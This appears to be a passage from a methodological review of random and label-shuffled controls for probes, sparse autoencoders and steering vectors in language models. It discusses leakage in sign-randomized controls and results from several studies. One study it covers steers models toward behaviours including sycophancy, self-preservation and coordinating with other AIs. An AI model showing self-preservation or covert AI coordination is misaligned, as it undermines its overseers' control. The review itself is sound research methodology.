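As the number of pairs grows, the leaked component and the rest of the shuffled vector shrink at the same rate. Matching the dose then scales the vector back up to full strength, which scales up the leak too. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula either, whereas for isotropic directions a large number of dimensions makes the cosine tiny.

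In an invented example with three pairs in two dimensions, let d₁ = (2, 1), d₂ = (2, 1) and d₃ = (2, −2). Their mean is (2, 0), so the real direction lies along the first axis.

| Signs | Sum of signed differences | Cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | (6, 0) | 1 |
| − + + | (2, −2) | 0.71 |
| + − + | (2, −2) | 0.71 |
| + + − | (2, 4) | 0.45 |

The other four sign patterns are mirror images, with cosines from −0.45 to −1. The spread over all eight is 0.74. Each pᵢ is 2 and rms(‖d‖) is √6, so A predicts 0.82, which is roughly right even for three pairs. If we copied each pair a hundred times, A would stay the same and the actual spread would be about 0.77, so the extra 297 pairs would not make the controls any less similar to the real vector.

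A² is the share of the differences' squared length that lies along the mean direction. In the audit A was 0.606, so one direction out of 5,120 accounted for 37% of the squared length. The measured spread was 0.577, close to the prediction. Luo and colleagues also simulated sign flips for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all from two related Qwen series. The correlation between A and the simulated spread was 0.979, and the spread was never below 0.44. The approximation is less accurate when some pairs' differences are much longer than others'.

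The positive controls avoided much of this problem because they used balanced signs, with eight plus and eight minus in every block of 16 pairs. The part of pᵢ that all pairs share then cancels, and only its variation between pairs can leak. In the invented example every pᵢ is 2, so with an even number of pairs every balanced control would be perpendicular to the real vector. The French vectors therefore probably had an easier test than the anti-sycophancy vector, and balanced signs also bring back the validity problem described above. The success of the French vectors doesn't show that a good vector can pass the original test.

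### A hard test, or a comparison with itself?

We can take the failure at face value. Luo and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance, and a draw isn't illegitimate because it resembles the real vector. Every ordinary permutation test includes labellings close to the true one. If the signs are exchangeable, p = 0.0156 is a valid p-value, and the paper keeps its negative verdict despite the leakage. (It would have been a pass at the more usual 5% level.)

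But an ideal vector would fail this test. If every pair had exactly the same difference d, each shuffled vector would be a multiple of d, and dose matching would make it either d or −d. About half the controls would then tie with the real vector, so p would be about 0.5. At matched strength, the test becomes harder to pass as the pairs become more consistent, even though consistency is desirable in a steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) investigates the average cosine between individual differences and their mean, a quantity close to A, as a predictor of reliable steering.

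The effect also levels off as the cosine rises. Directions with a cosine near 0.7 had 91% of the real vector's effect, and those near 0.9 had 97%. A close copy can therefore have a larger effect than the real vector if its remaining components happen to add even a little.

The comparison of the vector with itself therefore seems the better explanation for its failure on the average effect. We can learn little from the four exceedances about how much of the 4.23 units noise could produce. The isotropic average of 1.12 is a better figure to subtract, because isotropic directions contain almost none of the real direction. The vector would still have failed the audit without sign randomization, because isotropic directions beat it on the worst questions.

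Researchers can keep the sign-randomized control and report how much of the real vector it retains. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines next to the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

### When the best of many features was selected

The calculation so far assumes one vector chosen in advance. If researchers instead report the best of many candidates, they must repeat the whole search for each shuffle and compare the maximum from the real labels with the maxima from the shuffled labels.

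Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did this for Qwen3-1.7B. They asked the model introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical ones about recipes and cars. They then looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active in 1,633 introspective answers with a philosophical vocabulary than in 1,994 practical answers. The procedure was:

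1. For each feature, subtract its average activation in the practical answers from its average in the philosophical ones.
2. Record the largest difference over all features.
3. Deal the answers at random into groups of the original sizes.
4. Repeat the first two steps on the random groups, 200 times in all.

The real maximum was 31.55. The random maxima averaged 1.43 and mostly lay between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached the real maximum, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. The random maxima are also a benchmark for every other feature. The feature that the study ranked first, using a different score, had a difference of only 11.87, which is still far above the random range.

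Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used raw differences because standardized ones were misleading. Standardizing divides each difference by the spread across features. That spread is very small with random labels, so the largest standardized difference was larger for random labels than for real ones.

The p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. The answers came from 40 prompts, with up to 100 answers each, and answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so it would have been better to shuffle labels by whole prompt. One would also expect answers about consciousness to differ from answers about tomato soup in at least one of the autoencoder's 32,000 features.

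The same rule applies to any other choice made after seeing results. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, a neuroscience paper, describes a version for time series that flips the sign of participants' entire curves and records the largest test statistic across all time lags. Researchers who select the best steering layer by its results should redo the selection for every shuffled vector.

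### Shuffling labels in a study of self-explanations

Eftekharizadeh used a shuffled-label control to test whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often as a result, but in two of them fewer than 2% of the explanations mentioned the expert.

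For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded how the activations changed when the expert's choice moved from one wrong option to another. The study fitted a representation of each option letter to these changes and used the difference between two letters' representations as a direction. For the control, it randomly permuted the option letters separately for each training question and refitted the same activation changes. It then erased each direction at the point where the model had answered and measured how far this moved the model's prediction for the start of its explanation, relative to the movement caused by actually changing the expert's choice. To pass, the real direction needed a clear effect, and the whole 95% interval for the ratio of the control's effect to the real one had to be below 0.5.

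The results for Llama-3.2-3B show why the choice of control matters. The model's fitted option representations predicted activation changes on unseen questions very well (R² = 0.95). Erasing the real direction had the largest effect in the study, but this was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. The effect was larger than that of erasing covariance-matched random directions in all three seeds, so a paper with only that control could have reported a success. But the shuffled-label directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size.

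Leakage may have contributed, because the shuffled directions come from the same activation changes as the real one. It would also affect more controls under erasure than under steering, because erasing along v and along −v is the same operation. A control with a cosine of −0.8 to the real direction is then as close a copy as one with 0.8. With cosines like those in the sycophancy audit, about half of the controls would be close copies instead of a quarter. Permuting several letters is more complicated than flipping signs, so the formula for A does not apply directly, but the cosines are easy to compute.

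The permutation also changed which options the training questions compared, and the shuffled data linked more pairs of options than the real data did. Eftekharizadeh therefore describes the control as a stress test that does not isolate the identity of the expert's choice, and concludes only that this experiment did not establish a causal role for that identity in the explanation.

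## Probes and sparse autoencoders compared with random versions

Many steering and penalty methods take their directions from a tool that reads a model's activations, usually a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a random version of the tool scores about as well, the score is weak evidence that a direction represents the concept it is labeled with.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may score highly because the model represents the property or because the probe learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed using a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. In the control task, each distinct word had the same randomly chosen tag wherever it occurred,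 so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

The control gives each distinct word one random tag, so memorising the tags helps a probe on the test set too. Ordinary shuffled labels would not work here, because each occurrence of a word would get its own random tag. Nothing a probe memorised would carry over to new sentences, and even a probe with a huge capacity for memorising would score at chance.

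Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. It was 26.0 points for a linear probe (97.2 − 71.2) and 4.5 points for a small neural network with one hidden layer (97.3 − 92.8). The network is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

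Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached its score by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for that task only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had ranked as the most selective scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective. The paper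 questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe for complexity as well as for errors.

Recent papers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's chain of thought lead to success when patched in. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper adapts control tasks to test for this shortcut. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and another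 shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labelled probe with training on random rewards.

### Random probes for truth

Some probes look for truth without using labels. The best known is contrast-consistent search (Burns et al., 2022), which completes each question with "yes" and with "no", then looks for a direction along which the two completions get confident and opposite scores. Its success can't come from memorised labels, but a random direction might also succeed. Fabien Roger tested random linear probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) and found that they averaged about 75% accuracy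 on some of the easier datasets.

A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any truth direction, but also to everything else. Suppose the difference between the two completions' activations has a truth-related part of length m, whose sign depends on the right answer, and unrelated variation of typical length n. In d dimensions, a random direction picks up roughly m/√d of the first and n/√d of the second. The √d cancels, so only the ratio r = m/n matters.

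An unlabelled probe also can't tell which end of its direction means "true", so researchers usually score it the better way round. If the unrelated variation is roughly normal and spread over many dimensions, the average accuracy of a random probe is then

1/2 + arctan(r)/π.

For r = 1 this is 75%, and for r = 0.5 it is still 65%. A truth probe with 80% accuracy may therefore be much less impressive than a comparison with the 50% guessing rate suggests. The fair comparison is with many random probes, each also scored using whichever labelling gives the higher accuracy.

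### Randomized networks

Researchers can also keep the tool and randomize the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe an early example from image recognition. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, or trained it on shuffled labels, and found that many methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps often looked like the output of a simple edge detector, and they were still convincing because people find edges meaningful.

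*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this kind of check into a hypothesis test. The researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and on many networks with the same architecture but random weights, then uses the real score's rank among the random ones to compute the Monte Carlo p-value described earlier. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomized networks for each.

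The first task was to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on randomized networks. The second task was to predict part-of-speech tags, and only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on randomized networks. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations for their names. The initial word embeddings explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the final layers.

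A randomized network still receives the words, and its random layers pass on much of the information in them. Comparing it with the trained network therefore measures what training added, and the result depends on which weights the researcher randomizes. The geography experiment kept the trained embeddings, so it measured only what training the later layers added. The sentiment probe may still classify film reviews well, but its accuracy isn't evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

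Outperforming the randomized networks doesn't establish what the trained one is doing either. The paper gives the example of a network that copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either node shows that the other is sufficient. The explanation that uses only A and the one that uses only B both fit the network's normal behaviour perfectly, and we can't tell them apart by comparing with random weights. However, setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 reveals that the node matters.

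### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction. Adding up the directions of the active latents approximately reconstructs the original activations. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. This method can be misleading even without an SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a 2021 study in which the top examples for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

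*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on interpretability and reconstruction as SAEs trained on the real models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high interpretability scores for an SAE trained on a random GPT-2, but its features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE with another seed.

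In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomize the SAE itself. They first built artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents and used 20 at a time. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

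When all features were equally common, two types of SAE explained 67% of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, they explained 71% and recovered 225 (7%) and 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most frequent. Good reconstruction clearly doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. (A later version of the paper adds a fourth type, TopK, that did better on artificial data, though its advantage did not carry over to a real model.)

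The artificial problem may be unusually hard, however. According to the survey, recovering k active features out of N takes a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(N/k), even for someone who knows all the directions. For the artificial data with equally common features, k·ln(N/k) is about 102, and there are 100 dimensions. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues later trained on Gemma-2-2B used 160 of 73,728 latents at a time, in 2,304 dimensions. If the number of true features matches the number of latents, k·ln(N/k) would be about 981 for Gemma, or 43% of the number of dimensions, compared with 102% for the artificial data.

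For the real model, they built three partly random SAEs:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its encoder learns freely.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

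To score interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can make a model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris. In the main results, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing.

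### How random are the frozen versions?

No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and the share of each decoder direction's squared length that training could set.

| Version | Free share of decoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
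| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0% | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 100% | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The soft-frozen version also came close on interpretability, but it is only partly random because training can change its directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point w equals 0.8w + 0.6v, where v is a direction perpendicular to w. Training can choose v, which accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the squared length.

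Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting points having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but a latent can be useful at a lower cosine. Nearly every starting point is almost perpendicular to the feature, so training can reach a cosine of about 0.6 by setting v to the feature itself. In the sycophancy audit, vectors that were even less similar to the real one still had most of its effect.

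They would reply that stricter limits made little difference to the two task scores, since even at 0.95, editing only fell to 0.681. But the small part that training could still choose apparently contributed a lot to both editing and explained variance. A limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with any perpendicular direction, and removing this last 10% of freedom reduced editing from 0.681 to 0.562 and explained variance from 0.691 to 0.430.

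The editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing, because they average whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. From that baseline, the fully trained SAE gains 0.220 and the isotropic frozen decoder gains 0.062, or 28% as much. At the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a random version could match them while barely improving on doing nothing.

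Sparse probing is the stronger part of the case. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and the SAE with a covariance-matched frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With the better frozen decoder in each setting, the share ranged from 62% to 99% across two types of SAE and three layers. The paper attributes this to chance matches between concepts and some of the tens of thousands of latents. But probing uses the latents' activations, which the encoder computes, and the encoder in this baseline was fully trained. With a frozen random encoder, the share in the table's setting falls to 62%. Interpretability falls further, with only about 30% of that encoder's latents scoring above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

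So "match" is too strong a word for these results. In the significance tests in the later version of the paper, the fully trained SAEs did better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. There is still good support for the narrower conclusion that a high score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that an SAE's decoder directions are the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and examining the gaps separately for each metric.

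### Responses from SAE research

Chanin (2026), an SAE researcher, reached a similar view of the benchmarks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by measuring how much scores vary when the same SAE is tested again. The paper cites the frozen-baseline study without disputing it. On the sparse probing test, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different, which is more than the headline gap of 0.03. The threshold for interpretability is 0.016, so the gap there is probably real. A newer probing benchmark with 113 datasets instead of 5 has a threshold of only 0.004, and would test the frozen versions much more precisely.

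Chanin also ran a positive control on artificial data, using an SAE built to have all the right features. It scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a benchmark that measures how well an SAE can remove a spurious correlation, so we could learn nothing about SAEs from a random one doing well on that benchmark. Sparse probing was more reliable, and its scores generally rose with the true quality of the SAE.

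Trained SAEs do outperform random baselines in other comparisons. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, compares SAE latents with a dictionary of untrained random directions. The SAE latents scored higher on every interpretability measure it reports. To predict sample size, the method selected 107 latents when it used the SAE and 408 directions when it used the random dictionary.

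*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used trained SAE decoders as starting points for a slower algorithm that searches for the true features of artificial data. With a TopK decoder, the recovery score started at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds. With a random dictionary, it started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same score. The decoder had evidently learned a good deal about the right directions, although starting from it did not improve the final score.

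Training time may explain some of the disagreement. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained SAEs on a small modular arithmetic model and compared the decoders from different seeds. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the decoders agreed no more than random dictionaries would. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the random level. Stopping when the reconstruction error levelled off would have produced an SAE that reconstructed well but had directions another seed would not reproduce.

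## Steering vectors compared with random vectors

Random controls are easy to run for steering because a new random vector needs no training, only a new set of answers. At least five studies have run them besides the sycophancy audit described earlier, and four of these were already discussed for how they built their controls. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) steer a model's parallel attempts at a task away from each other to make them more varied.

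| Study | Models | Behaviour | Random draws | Matched by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | Four chat models, 7–8 billion parameters | Seven, including sycophancy and refusal | 20 per setting for each of three controls | Length or KL divergence | Real vector beat nearly all draws in most settings |
| *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* | Three chest X-ray models | Diagnosing pneumonia | 20 per vector | Length | At least five of nine vectors fell within or near the random range |
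| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-1.1-2B | Variety of software tests | One seed | Nominal strength | Random vectors gave much of the gain in Qwen, almost none in Gemma |
| *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* | OLMo-3.1-32B | Social events in stories | 1 | Length | Real vector won, but the random one also moved the score |
| *What Does Activation Steering Control?* | Four chat models, 7–9 billion parameters | Judging social norms | 5 | Length | Real vector won, largely by favouring certain answer letters |

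### Seven behaviours in four models

*How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) is the broadest of these studies and the most favourable to steering. It built CAA vectors for sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AIs. For each behaviour and model, it chose the layer where steering worked best on validation questions. It then chose the most effective strength in each direction that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The study fixed the resulting 109 distinct settings before testing them on new questions.

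Every question offered two answers, and the score was the probability that the model gave to the one showing the behaviour. The CAA vectors moved this probability in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. At each setting, the study also tried 20 random vectors of the same length, 20 label-shuffled vectors, and 20 random vectors adjusted to cause the same KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours. Pooling its results for the four models gives:

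| Control | Average gain of the control | Settings where CAA exceeded the control's 97.5th percentile | Lowest and highest share in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 (96.3%) | 90.6%, 100% |
| Equal KL divergence | 0.003 | 92 of 109 (84.4%) | 80.0%, 91.3% |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 79 of 109 (72.5%) | 53.1%, 95.7% |

With 20 draws, a vector exceeds the 97.5th percentile only if it scores higher than all of them, or all but one. A vector no better than its controls would do this in about 5 to 10 of the 109 settings, so CAA did far better than chance against all three controls.

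Average gain is a misleading measure of how strong the three controls are. All three look equally weak because each is as likely to produce a vector as its opposite, and the effects of the two tend to cancel. The average can therefore be near zero however strong the individual draws are. Suppose ten random vectors raised a behaviour by 0.20 and ten lowered it by 0.20. Their average gain would be zero, so CAA would appear better by its full 0.124, even though half of the random vectors raised the behaviour more than CAA did.

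If control vectors have a near-zero average gain, we can rule out the explanation that pushing the model in any direction at all promotes the behaviour. To find out whether an arbitrary direction could have done as well as the steering vector, we need the upper tail of their gains. On Llama 3.1, shuffled vectors had an average gain of 0.003, against 0.088 for CAA, yet CAA exceeded their 97.5th percentile in only 17 of 32 settings. The sycophancy audit found that shuffled vectors can contain much of the real direction, which is probably why they were the hardest control to beat.

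Another option is to give each random vector whichever sign works better on the validation questions, since a researcher with a random vector could do that too. Positive and negative effects would then no longer cancel out in the control's average.

Matching by KL divergence also made a difference. In Mistral, CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile in all 30 settings when the random vectors had equal length, but in only 24 when they disturbed the output equally. Some of the equal-length vectors had evidently been too weak a control. (Matching succeeded for only 82% of the attempted controls in Mistral, so this comparison is less complete than in the other models.)

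All of the controls used the layer and strength chosen for the CAA vector. The gain hardly fell on new questions, from 0.125 to 0.124, so little of it came from luck in that choice. But the CAA vector still had the advantage of being tuned. Random vectors might work better at another layer, and the study did not search for one.

The comparison with random vectors also covers only the two-choice questions. In a separate test, the models wrote free text, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded it from 0 to 4 for the behaviour. Sycophancy responded as intended, averaging 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. General disturbance would likely produce this pattern, and a few random vectors in the free-text test could have checked whether it did.

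With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the protected benchmarks, fell by 10.24 points on average. Random vectors could also show whether this side effect came from steering the particular behaviours or whether adding any vector of that size would reduce accuracy.

### Chest X-rays and an easy way to score well

*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* asked three models whether X-rays showed pneumonia and compared the scores they gave to "Yes" and "No". It tested three steering vectors in each model. One came from 30 statements affirming pneumonia and 30 denying it, and another from 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 without. The third came from contrasting prompts that call for "yes" with ones that call for "no", and was meant as a control for the answer itself.

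The researchers tested 45 combinations of layer and strength for each steering vector on 100 images and kept the best combination. They then tested 20 random vectors at the chosen layer and strength. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases that a model detects with the share of its pneumonia diagnoses that are correct.

At a fixed decision threshold, steering with the yes/no vector raised MedGemma's F1 from 0.576 to 0.873, slightly more than steering with the vector from medical statements (0.868) or the one from X-rays (0.859).

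This can happen because the test set has 390 images with pneumonia and 234 without, so a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 2·390/(2·390 + 234) = 0.769. Any vector that pushes MedGemma far enough towards "yes" can therefore raise its F1 by almost 0.2 without improving its reading of the images. Some random vectors apparently do this too. The yes/no and X-ray vectors for MedGemma fell within or near the random range, as the CheXOne vectors did.

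The researchers then used another 100 images to choose the best threshold for each condition. With these thresholds, unsteered MedGemma scored 0.891 and the steered versions scored between 0.885 and 0.899. The vector from medical statements had clearly beaten its random controls at the fixed threshold, so its direction affected the score, but it didn't improve diagnosis.

The third model, NV-Reason, did improve after calibration. Its F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.862 with the vector derived from statements and to 0.873 with the one derived from X-rays, and both 95% intervals for the gain excluded zero. However, the starting F1 of 0.7692 is exactly what a model would score by calling every image pneumonia, so steering was compared with a very weak baseline. The unsteered model also gave almost no probability to either "Yes" or "No" as its next word, while the X-ray vector raised their combined probability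 to about 25%.

The steering vectors may have made NV-Reason better at recognising pneumonia, or they may only have made it answer in the required form. Random vectors could help separate these explanations, but the study compared them with the steering vectors only at the fixed threshold, so its most promising result has no random control.

### When the goal is variety

Noise seems more likely to help when the aim is to make answers differ from each other. Zhu and colleagues asked models to write 20 tests for each program in a set. They measured coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test runs. At every token, their method uses the activations of the 20 parallel attempts to compute a separate steering vector for each attempt. The vectors are perpendicular to each other and spread the activations apart by maximising the volume the activations span.

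At a sampling temperature of 0.2, where a model normally repeats itself a lot, random vectors produced 62% of the full method's gain in Qwen3-1.7B but only about 1% in Gemma-1.1-2B. Qwen covered 4.4% of lines without steering, 58.4% with random vectors and 91.4% with the full method, while Gemma covered 1.4%, 1.9% and 39.0%. At a temperature of 1.0, where ordinary sampling already gives more variety, Qwen covered 60.0%, 71.7% and 91.1%, so random vectors produced 38% of the gain.

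Steering changed how many of Qwen's tests were valid code, as well as their variety. At the lower temperature, 8% were valid without steering, 18% with random vectors and 73% with the full method. Much of the extra coverage may therefore come from more of the tests running. This suggests that the unsteered model was stuck in an unhelpful way of answering, and that even a random vector could sometimes get it out.

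The method starts from random directions perpendicular to the current activations and improves them in a single step. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other anyway, so requiring them to be perpendicular probably contributes little. The remaining 33 points of coverage in Qwen at the lower temperature more likely come from the improvement step or from a difference in effective strength.

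Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which pushes each attempt away from the average of all 20. With the stronger of two settings, in Qwen at the lower temperature, 63% of its tests ran without errors, compared with 42% for the full method, but its tests covered only 62% of the lines. Someone who wanted working tests more than broad coverage might prefer the simpler method.

### A random vector that moved the score

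*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from social events, such as a new alliance or a quarrel, in the stories it wrote. The steering direction came from a probe trained to predict whether the next event would be social. The study generated 100 stories per condition at six strengths. The table gives differences in the average percentage of a story's events that were social. The second-column figures for strength 8 can be calculated from the others.

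| Strength | Random vs no steering | Towards social, vs no steering | Towards social, vs random | Away from social, vs no steering | Away from social, vs random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3.05 | +3.60 | +6.65 | −13.69 | −10.64 |
| 16 | −6.58 | +17.13 | +23.70 | −24.36 | −17.78 |
| 32 | −7.81 | +26.07 | +33.88 | −32.70 | −24.88 |

The random vector has an effect of its own, so using it as the baseline makes steering towards social events look stronger and steering away from them look weaker. At strength 8, steering towards social events had no significant effect compared with no steering (p = 0.153), but it did significantly better than the random vector (p = 0.0063). Nearly half of the 6.65-point gap between the two vectors came from the random vector's fall below the unsteered result.

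Half the difference between the results of steering in the two directions is also useful, because it doesn't depend on the control. At strength 16 it is about 20.7 points, whether we compare against no steering or the random vector. Any effect that steering has regardless of its sign cancels out. But this calculation can't replace random vectors, because it doesn't measure how often an arbitrary direction would have an effect of 20.7 points.

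We also can't tell from a single random vector why the score fell. Adding any vector of that size might make OLMo write fewer social events, or this one might happen to point slightly away from them. An easy first test would be to add the opposite of the random vector. If the score fell again, general disturbance would be the better explanation, whereas a rise would point to the vector's direction.

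The random vector had the same length as the steering vector but may have damaged the stories less. At strength 32, steering towards social events produced seven stories with no recognisable events and five that an automatic grader flagged as degenerate, while the random vector produced none of either. Still, the large effects at strengths 16 and 32 go in both intended directions, and a random drift of 7 or 8 points is too small to explain them.

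Steering worked in OLMo but not in Gemma. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, both steering directions lowered Gemma's social score at high strengths, and much of the text became incoherent. Yet probes predicted upcoming events better in Gemma than in OLMo. The researchers ran the main experiment only on OLMo, where the pilot had worked, so the result amounts to success in one of two models.

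### Steering towards a letter

The steering vectors in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* beat random ones partly because they encode the answer's letter. The study used questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. It built its vectors from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant.

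A vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" also moves it from A to C under the original lettering, where A means "taboo" and C means "expected". The letters can be reassigned so that A means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal". Steering should then raise A relative to B if the vector represents the meanings, but should still raise C relative to A if it represents the letters.

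With the original letters, steering shifted the model's log-probability score in the intended direction by 4.63 more than the random vectors did on average. Under the other five letter assignments, steering still shifted the score towards the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13 more than the random vectors did. The shift towards the correct meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 and was always smaller than the shift towards the original letters.

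Letters usually stay in the same place, so the vector's effect might have depended on an answer's position rather than its letter. To separate the two, the study combined all six assignments of meanings, all six orders of the answers, and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), for a total of 108 conditions. In all four models, the effect depended more on the label than on the position. A vector built with A, B and C also worked with the corresponding X, Y and Z, but less strongly.

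Random vectors are a poor test for this because they have almost no component along the directions that control the letters. The study found a subspace of at most 16 dimensions in which small pushes change the model's preference between letters. On average, a random vector in these models has less than 0.5% of its squared length in that subspace. The CAA vectors had 15.4%, and this part alone produced 96.3% of their effect on the letters. The other 84.6% produced 1.0%.

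A random vector with 15.4% of its squared length in the same subspace would be a fairer control, but reassigning the letters is simpler and tests the suspected confound directly. The letter effect also depends on where the steering vector comes from. It fell by 98.3% when the study computed the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question and answer options.

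Whether a vector has this problem depends on the model and the task, so a researcher has to run the check for each. Across the 108 conditions, Qwen's vectors followed meaning more than letters, unlike those of the other three models. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors followed letters on average, though Qwen's were again an exception. In a task about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the average effect followed meaning under all five reassignments.

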